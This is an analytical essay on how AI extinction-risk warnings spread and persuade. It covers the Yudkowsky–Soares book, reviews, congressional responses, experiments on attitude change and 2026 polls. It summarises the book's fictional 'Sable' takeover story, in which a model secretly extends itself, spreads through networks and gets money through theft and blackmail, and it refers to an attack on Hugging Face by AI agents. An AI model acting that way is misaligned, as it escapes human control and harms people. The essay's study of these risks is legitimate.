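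The books differ most in what a persuaded reader could do next. In his preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had tried to make the book easy to read but had not quite succeeded, and that he had pictured an earlier version of himself as the reader. Readers who were convinced but had no talent for mathematics or philosophy could do little about the risk. Only researchers can carry out Russell's remedy. Ord gives ordinary readers more options. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, but he divides readers' attention by also asking them to care about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

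In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask lay readers for political action, such as contacting their representatives and being willing to march. *Superintelligence* could do what Bostrom hoped by drawing a few hundred able people into research, the sort of growth the field wanted at the time. The 2025 book could recruit just as many researchers and still fail, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect research to succeed in time.

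### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title leaves out the conditions in the full claim, which MIRI quotes in its appeal to donors. The full claim applies to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and based on anything like the present understanding of AI.

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and nobody can read off from those numbers what the system has learned.
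2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wanted things. It keeps steering towards a result when something gets in the way.
3. The goals it ends up with will not be the ones its trainers had in mind. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and it produced a species that invented contraception.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and without humans who might interfere. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to remove people even if it bore them no ill will.
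5. If it came to a conflict, the superintelligence would win.
6. Engineers usually learn from failures. The first failure of a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligent AI. They put a story about an invented model called Sable between their argument and their proposed remedy. In Linß's summary, Sable secretly extends itself, spreads through company networks once its developers release it, and gets money for more chips through cryptocurrency theft and blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when or how a real takeover would happen. Linß thought their case plausible and was unnerved by how much of the Sable story resembled the real world.

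The most interesting objections are to particular steps in the argument. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk* magazine, pointed out that today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. If so, the first step counts partly against the third, because a system grown from human text may be less alien than one that engineers wrote by hand. She also complained that Yudkowsky had formed his view when he expected a quite different kind of AI, and had not changed it when neural networks arrived. When a reader quoted her at length under MIRI's appeal for donations, a MIRI employee replied that the kind of AI had never been crucial, since any system powerful enough to do what people want from it would be very hard to make safe, and that growing a system makes this harder. Another commenter thought the employee had retreated from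 the book's claim that everyone dies, because "very hard to make safe" leaves room for a superintelligence that takes over and then strikes a bargain with people.

A philosophical essay, The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, disputes the second step of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win, and answer that this depends on how readers define the word. The essay objects that the question isn't only verbal, because whether a machine really wants things affects what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Stockfish will beat almost anybody whatever word one uses, but it has never tried to stop anyone from closing the program. It shows that a machine can pursue a goal within a game without being conscious, while the argument requires machines that pursue goals outside games. Behaviour such as the Hugging Face break-in is better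 evidence for such machines than chess is.

### The launch and the reviews

MIRI started promoting the book months before publication. In *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bourgon (2025) asked supporters for early orders and for contacts at large podcasts, and offered an event for those who had ordered. He advised against buying copies just to inflate sales. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic non-fiction and eighth for hardcovers. A forum post celebrating this, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, credited a large part of the community with trying hard to make it happen. One reader replied that the book had few reviews on Amazon and wondered what the list really meant. Another answered that bookshops pay attention to it.

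They were both partly right. A place on the list gets a book onto tables at the front of shops, but a well-organised community could place a fair share of 10,000 early orders by itself, and most of those buyers would already agree with the book. In its accounts of the launch, MIRI reports list positions and view counts but not copies sold. Most of the new audience probably came from the authors' interviews with CNN, NPR, Ezra Klein, the YouTube educator Hank Green and many others.

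MIRI wrote that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in, as the authors had expected. The fundraiser that followed raised about $3.4 million including matched donations, according to MIRI. That was 56% of the target but still the best result in MIRI's history. The book may well have helped, but this was also the first fundraiser MIRI had run since 2019, and interest in AI had grown greatly since then.

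Reviewers disagreed about the book. Stephen Marche panned it in the *New York Times*, while *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible put it among their best of the year. The *Guardian*'s favourable review, Shariatmadari's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), noted that history is full of failed prophecies of doom and that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest, but observed that somebody can be an overconfident serial doom-monger "and still be right". The title of Kraus's review in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), fairly summarises the sceptical position. One long and admiring review, *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggested adding "probably" to the title and predicted that the core ideas would be new to many of the readers who mattered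 most.

A few readers reported changing their minds. In a piece titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares and that the least he could do was update, and he urged his readers to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares's book still reaches people who had not planned to read it. The environmental blogger Jeremy Williams reviewed it in November 2026, although it had not been on his reading list and he found its title hyperbolic (Williams, 2026, *Book review*). MIRI also points to a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares. But none of this shows how many readers came to believe the argument, or for how long.

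### Generals and officials on the back cover

The endorsements are the best evidence for the indirect route. Bourgon collected praise from four people with careers in American national security.

- Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised President Obama on nuclear weapons, called the book a compelling case and said governments must act together.
- Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but that this might be a failure of imagination and that the proposals deserved serious consideration.
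- R.P. Eddy, a former director at the White House National Security Council, told people to read the book and "demand the guardrails".
- Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said the issue demanded attention whether or not readers agreed with the predictions.

Only Wolfsthal plainly endorses the argument. Shanahan doubts its conclusion, and Spaulding carefully avoids taking a side. But their disagreement hardly matters for the second version of the indirect route, which depends on respectable people putting their names on a book with that title.

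Commenters under Bourgon's post argued about how much the blurbs prove. One called them filtered evidence, since a publicity team can approach as many famous people as it likes and print only the compliments. Someone who had helped send the book out replied that they had not approached many people, and had expected most of those who praised it to disagree. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who gave a blurb, had earlier written about fears of extinction in terms that one long-time reader considered scornful. A third commenter argued that blurbs are extremely weak evidence that the book is correct, but reasonable evidence about what prominent people will now say in public, because other AI safety projects had sought similar endorsements for years and failed to get them.

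However, all four national security endorsers were out of office. Bourgon reported that many serving legislators, executive branch officials and their staff had declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. In Granovetter's model, they would be people who speak out only after more others have done so.

### What happened in Congress

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026. In late February he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable, and the announcement cites the book, according to MIRI (2026). This is the book's best-documented political effect, because it is on the public record and does not depend on the authors' word. The effect is also small, and a politician who already wanted such a bill might cite a bestseller just because it is convenient.

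MIRI's other claims are harder to check. It reports that members of Congress told it the book had influenced them, that its meetings with policymakers have become more productive, and that strangers now take the problem more seriously. All of this may be true, but the reports come from people who wanted the book to succeed, and AI was becoming more capable and more frightening every month, which could explain some of the change. When a reader of the donation appeal asked which past projects had been successes and how MIRI could tell, an employee answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk". In the same appeal, MIRI said it still needed to hire someone to measure which kinds of communication work.

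Senator Bernie Sanders may be the strongest example of a politician influenced by a popular book. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Soares, along with other researchers, at MIRI's office in Berkeley. He later released a video of the meeting, and a two-minute extract went viral. Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* reports that he told a Stanford audience that month that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about what was coming, and called for the country to "slow this thing down". In March he introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres and spoke of a threat to "our very survival as human beings", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. In September he became the first prominent American politician to call for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).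 His Senate office's *Press Releases* date the bill for the ban to 23 September.

Sanders was worried about AI before he met the two authors, so the indirect route may not have worked as neatly as that sequence suggests, although his bill asks for much of what they want. In the summer of 2025, before the book was on sale, he told Gizmodo that very knowledgeable people feared humans would lose control of AI, and that he had just spoken to one of them. The book's website includes the remark in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, next to similar ones that other American politicians made that summer. He had also held a series of meetings with industry leaders on the same trip to California. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that he heard from more researchers, including Tegmark, in April 2026. When he announced the ban, he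 pointed to the Hugging Face attack and to AI executives' own admissions.

Most likely, the meeting gave Senator Sanders, who was already worried, clearer arguments and a good video, and the events of the summer did more to bring about a bill. The book probably helped its authors get the meeting. It can't have been essential, since Sanders was consulting experts before it came out.

### The warning that helped to found OpenAI

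Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the hardest case for the indirect strategy of raising awareness through popular books. It reached the kind of readers the strategy is aimed at, but some of them responded by trying to build the superintelligent AI it warned about.

The evidence linking Bostrom's book to the founding of OpenAI comes mostly from the founders' statements. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. That May, he told Musk in an email later disclosed in their legal dispute that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen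 anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men and several others announced OpenAI that December. In 2023, Altman said that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start the company and had probably done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

These statements show that two founders admired the book, shared its fear and gave that fear as a reason to build AI, but not that the book caused the fear. Musk said in a June 2014 interview that he had invested in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought that January, to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. *Superintelligence* was published weeks after the interview. Altman's later tribute is to Yudkowsky, whose influence in 2014 came through blog posts and private contacts.

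Defenders of public warnings can reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway. Google already owned DeepMind, neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, and there was a lot of money to be made. This is very plausible for AI in general but less so for OpenAI, which did more than any other company to start the present race by releasing ChatGPT. If the warnings brought the race forward by even a year or two, they left technical researchers with less of the time they badly needed. Bostrom would have recognised the problem, because adding a team usually makes disaster more likely in the race model he published with Armstrong and Shulman the year before his book.

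The warnings also helped AI safety research. Musk gave $10 million for it in January 2015, and many of the people who now work on alignment came to it through Bostrom or Yudkowsky. No one knows whether these benefits outweigh the warnings' role in the founding of OpenAI, because we can't observe how the decade would have gone without Bostrom's book.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less likely than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to draw readers into building AI, mostly because it came out later. By 2025 investors had already heard that AI might be powerful, so a bestseller could add few developers who were not already in the race. The book's message also differs, but that offers less protection. Bostrom wrote as if someone would eventually build superintelligence and should do it carefully, and an ambitious reader could easily see himself as the careful builder.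 Yudkowsky and Soares try to rule this out in their title, since "anyone" includes careful builders. But a reader who accepts that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and rejects the claim that nobody could control it, will still find reasons in the book to build it.

OpenAI's founding is a poor argument for keeping quiet about AI risk, though some people use it as one. The warnings that Altman credits to Yudkowsky circulated for years among a small group of technologists and investors, not a mass audience. Altman says they also helped DeepMind get funding when few people took human-level AI seriously. A frightening book doesn't enable an ordinary reader, such as a nurse, to start an AI company. The people who could start one were wealthy and well connected, and advocates had been talking to them privately all along.

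## Whether hearing the argument changes people's minds

People who could never start an AI company can still add to public concern, but only if they believe the warning when they hear it. Researchers can test this second premise more directly than the others, by showing people an article, a video or a talk about extinction and measuring whether their survey answers change. Several researchers have done this since 2022. People usually become more concerned, but mostly by modest amounts, and hardly anyone has checked whether the change lasts.

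### Surveys before and after a news item

The Existential Risk Observatory ran an early test of this in December 2022. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of ten groups of 50 read or watched one item about the danger from AI. Before and after, participants answered the foundation's open question about likely causes of extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a hundred years.

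On average, 40% of participants named AI for the first time or ranked it higher after seeing an article or video. The figure ranged from 26% to 64% depending on which one they saw. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

In April 2023 the foundation repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, and also asked how concerned people were on a scale from 0 to 10. Mean concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* produced the largest rise in the mean estimated probability of extinction, 11 percentage points, while another *TIME* article, which the foundation's director co-wrote, produced a rise of only about 4. The foundation also asked whether participants would vote for a moratorium on AI. That question is more directly about political support than a probability estimate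 is, although saying yes in a survey requires no commitment.

The foundation concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because items from *The Economist* and CNN did well and those from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted, mostly did badly. This is plausible, but the items also differed in length, content and who appeared in them. With only 50 people per item, a result such as 48% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points.

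The open question has a worse problem, which is that someone who has just read that AI might cause extinction can answer "AI" without believing the article. The percentage estimates are more informative, but the foundation collected them within minutes of people seeing the item and had no control group. It acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects, and cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist.

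Wilson, the essayist who wants a mass movement, ran a smaller pilot. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts, and after about three minutes 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. That result deserves little weight, because he asked people only afterwards whether the reading had changed their minds, and three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned". Twenty of the participants were also his friends and relatives. The four texts did not differ significantly in their effects, so the pilot can't show which argument works best.

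### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied people who heard the argument for an hour. About 180 people came to a Harvard book talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections gathered from colleagues, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

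Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. In the main question, they estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that outsiders largely did not impede the companies. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also said how confident they were and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction.

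Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

The mean gives a better idea of the size of the effect than the median does. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are sorted, and because the ranges are so wide, it either stays the same or jumps. If 44 people had chosen 60% or more before the talk and one more person did so afterwards, the median would move up a whole range. That would look like a rise of 20 points, although the other 88 people had not changed their answers.

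People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing before. None of the ten self-described experts moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's objections, but call this result tentative because only two people moved. Experts had probably also heard the argument many times, so they had less reason to change their minds in either direction.

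The pattern among newcomers is encouraging for campaigners, since most of the public are newcomers. But newcomers are also the people least able to spot a gap in an argument, so their change of mind shows that the talk was persuasive, not that it was right. The survey also measured earlier familiarity only after the event, when people shaken by the talk might well have decided that they had known little beforehand. That alone could produce some of the gradient.

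*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation doesn't show that learning the arguments makes experts worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about safety.

The Harvard audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023. Of the audience, 93% already agreed with the statement about extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are likely to be unusually worried or curious. This could make the effect look larger than it would be elsewhere, because they were willing to listen, or smaller, because many already largely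 agreed.

Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left early because the talk had failed to convince them, the results from the matched group would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the mean rise for everyone who took the first survey would have been between 4 and 5 points instead of 6.

Soares also had an interest in the result, because he co-wrote both the book and the study. He and Kestin described most of these weaknesses and gave enough detail for readers to check their conclusions. The result is still good evidence that a willing audience can become more worried in an hour, but it is much weaker evidence about everyone else.

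### What a before-and-after survey cannot show

Without a control group, no one can tell how much of the change came from the argument. People may revise a hasty first answer simply because someone asks them again. They may also guess what the questioner hopes to hear and say it, which psychologists call a demand effect. The Harvard survey was anonymous, which probably reduced this effect, but attendees had just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone.

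Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of genuine changes in belief. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who wanted to please the speaker or were swept along by a good performance might also report more confidence.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls that AI Impacts ran with about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave a new estimate. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was only about 1.3%.

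One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. Their estimates also moved much more, both up and down, when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

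In the first, smaller poll, counterarguments appeared under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, and the average estimate then rose. The Harvard audience heard objections and still became more worried, but Soares could answer those objections. The most useful lesson for campaigners may be that an argument that persuades people only until they hear the other side will fail in an election campaign. Studies that leave out the counterarguments can't detect this weakness.

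AI Impacts described its polls as small and scrappy, and its participants sometimes gave answers that made little sense. One rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. It is hard to say what such a number measures. The second premise also requires people to *understand* the risk, and the studies provide almost no evidence on that, since none reports testing whether participants could explain afterwards why a machine might resist being switched off.

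Nor does a higher estimate show that anyone will act on it, as the example of Dana, the worried nurse, makes clear.

### Experiments with a control group

When people are randomly assigned to see a warning or to join a control group, any later difference between the groups probably comes from what they saw. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, which used a control group and had 1,200 American participants. Frightening messages about extinction raised perceptions of the risk and support for a pause. Conveying that regulation could work seemed even more important for increasing support for regulation. Roniger thought the study too limited to support firm recommendations.

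Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

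Participants then rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. In the first experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.25. A difference of this size would result if about a quarter of participants raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the evidence for a difference was weaker.

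Reading a few headlines can make people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi found the same effect when they repeated the experiment. This is stronger evidence for the second premise than the before-and-after surveys, although the effect is small. A control group doesn't remove demand effects, because participants who had just read five headlines about extinction could easily guess the subject of the study. The experiments also don't show how long the worry lasted.

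### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test critics' objection that warning people about extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). If the critics are right, an awareness campaign could do harm even if it convinced everyone it reached.

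The headlines did not have this effect consistently. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction slightly increased people's ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of five. In the third, the increase was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

The exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction objection predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In the third and largest experiment, the difference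 was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The second result was most likely a fluke. But half the participants in that experiment were British and the third had only Americans, so the experiments don't rule out some distraction in Britain. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes rightly said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

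Some critics make a different claim, that attention to extinction risk can displace other AI harms from institutions' agendas. A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only free session on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. A survey of individuals would not detect this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which does not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

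*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this institutional version into steps. In one form, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The first step is doubtful because ChatGPT could easily have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. The second doesn't necessarily follow, since more money and interest might also bring more scrutiny. The objection is stronger when applied to executives who warn about the distant future while resisting regulation today, and *Examining Popular Arguments* accepts that they could distract from current harms.

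The evidence is therefore enough to reject the objection for newspaper readers, but only partly for governments. Campaigners could reduce the remaining danger by supporting measures that address both kinds of harm, such as independent testing, though a worldwide ban on superintelligence would do little about biased hiring software.

### The study that would settle the matter

Hoes and Gilardi's data and both of the Existential Risk Observatory's rounds predate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and a real incident may persuade people whom a prediction does not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants reacted continuously to a spoken message. In late July, the message cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which fairly often convinced liberals but not conservatives. In August, Engagious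 replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

Engagious gives no sample size and had no control group, and in its August script it also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. But the finding is plausible, and it suggests that experiments from 2024 could understate the effect of a warning now. The effect could instead be smaller now, since more people have already heard the argument and, as at Harvard, those who know it well change their views less.

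A better study would use a representative sample instead of an audience that chose to come. Researchers would randomly assign participants to watch either a film presenting the extinction argument or an equally long and gripping film about something else. A third group could see the argument together with the best objections to it. Everyone would answer questions about their beliefs and understanding soon afterwards, and again six months later in a survey that did not seem connected to the first. Researchers would also give everyone the chance to take a real action, such as emailing an elected representative, and count how many did.

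If everyone also gave an estimate beforehand, the film's effect would be the change in the group that saw it minus the change in the control group. Suppose the viewers' mean estimate rises from 20% to 30%, and the control group's rises from 20% to 26% just because people thought about the question twice. A before-and-after survey of the viewers alone would show an effect of 10 points, but the film's real effect would be 4 points. If the gap between the groups had shrunk to 1 point six months later, three-quarters of the effect would have faded.

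Small lasting effects take many people to detect. For an 80% chance of finding an effect of size *δ* at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*²/*δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If *σ* is 25 percentage points and the lasting effect is 3, each group needs about 1,090 people. If 40% of participants ignored the second survey, the researchers would have to start with about 1,820 per group, or 3,640 for two groups. The Harvard study had 89.

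Researchers have already done most parts of this separately. In a climate study, a Stanford laboratory randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to different messages or exercises and then offered them ways to act, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an immigration experiment in which researchers measured opinions immediately after a video or conversation and again five weeks later.

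The nearest equivalent on AI risk is a British trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay, reports that the trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, and that over a quarter of them signed a real petition for regulation. Reading about extinction moved people to act less than reading about any other harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also found extinction the weakest theme in their comparison of messages. The essay mentions no later follow-up. Its petition figure combines the readers for all the harms, so it does not show how many signed because they read about extinction.

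In June 2026, another randomised experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, showed people videos about AI, but its registered outcomes concern jobs, redistribution and regulation, not extinction. No published study appears to have tested the extinction argument with random assignment, a control group and a follow-up months later.

Cost is unlikely to be the reason. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for message experiments. At that price per participant, the first round of a study with 3,640 participants would cost about $30,000, or 0.3% of what MIRI received from Moskovitz alone.

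## How many people are worried, and how much it matters to them

Experiments measure how a message affects the people who see it, but politicians facing an election care about the whole electorate, which national polls measure better. By September 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters they worried about AI threatening humanity. Far fewer ranked AI among the issues that mattered most to them, though their number was rising fast.

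### How the question changes the answer

Politico and the London pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, just after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The majority in the headline is the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, and excluding those who called it moderate leaves 37%.

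Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two results look similar, but being concerned about a risk is different from thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might call it unlikely and still be very concerned, because everyone would die.

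Other pollsters have asked about likelihood, about a hypothetical future, or about other people's fears. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 8,559 people what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, and the climate campaign group Climate Power (2026) published the answers. In Russia, the firm Russian Field asked 1,800 adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated, as the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reported in *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026).

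| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Most worried answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
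| Blue Rose, 22–25 January | Whether AI smarter than humans would help or harm people | 69% mostly harmful |
| Russian Field, 3–6 November | Whether fears of losing control of AI are justified | 18% definitely, 41% mostly |

Many people express concern when surveys ask how they feel about AI or ask them to imagine a world in which it has overtaken them, but far fewer do when asked what they expect to happen. Blue Rose's respondents could answer without believing that anyone would build such an AI, and "harm to people" includes unemployment as well as extinction.

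Many worried people also have something other than an AI takeover in mind. When Quinnipiac University made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. People who feared both had to pick one, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The difference matters for policy because a government could reduce misuse by restricting who can use a powerful model, but that would not help if the developer itself could not control the model.

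### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development to reduce risks, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it, because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Pausing led by 48% to 31%, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) adds that 22% did not know. Pausing led among both people who voted for Trump in 2024, by 44% to 40%, and those who voted for Kamala Harris, by 58% to 28%.

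When Quinnipiac University offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. If the two samples held the same views, at least 18 of the 48 percentage points in Politico's poll came from people who would not have chosen a stop from Quinnipiac's longer list. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner for a pause can therefore claim the support of nearly half the public or less than a third, depending on whether the poll offers a milder option.

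Support for a slowdown is broader. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). From 24 to 28 September, the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults on a different question, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The AP-NORC survey deserves particular weight because NORC recruits its panel by random sampling.

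Pollsters get even larger majorities when they set safety against speed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a split of 80% to 20% on a similar question in December 2025. These questions reveal little about what voters would give up for safety, because hardly anyone describes their own preference as unsafe and irresponsible. Quinnipiac University at least mentioned a drawback, and 86% still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

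The public may support a ban on superintelligence more readily than a stop to all powerful AI. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. One likely reason is that such a ban wouldn't take away anything people already use. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 56% of Americans said they used AI every week, including about a third of those who viewed it unfavourably.

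Few Americans expect developers to deal with the problem themselves. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let people name the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% named independent experts, compared with 21% for AI companies.

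### Most of the worry is older than the warnings

Earlier polls suggest that people were already worried before the alarming news that coincided with the September polls. A July press release, EIN Presswire's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), cites a YouGov poll from December 2025 in which 77% were concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity, slightly more than Quinnipiac's 73% nine months later. The polls asked different questions, so concern may not have fallen, but the comparison doesn't suggest that it surged.

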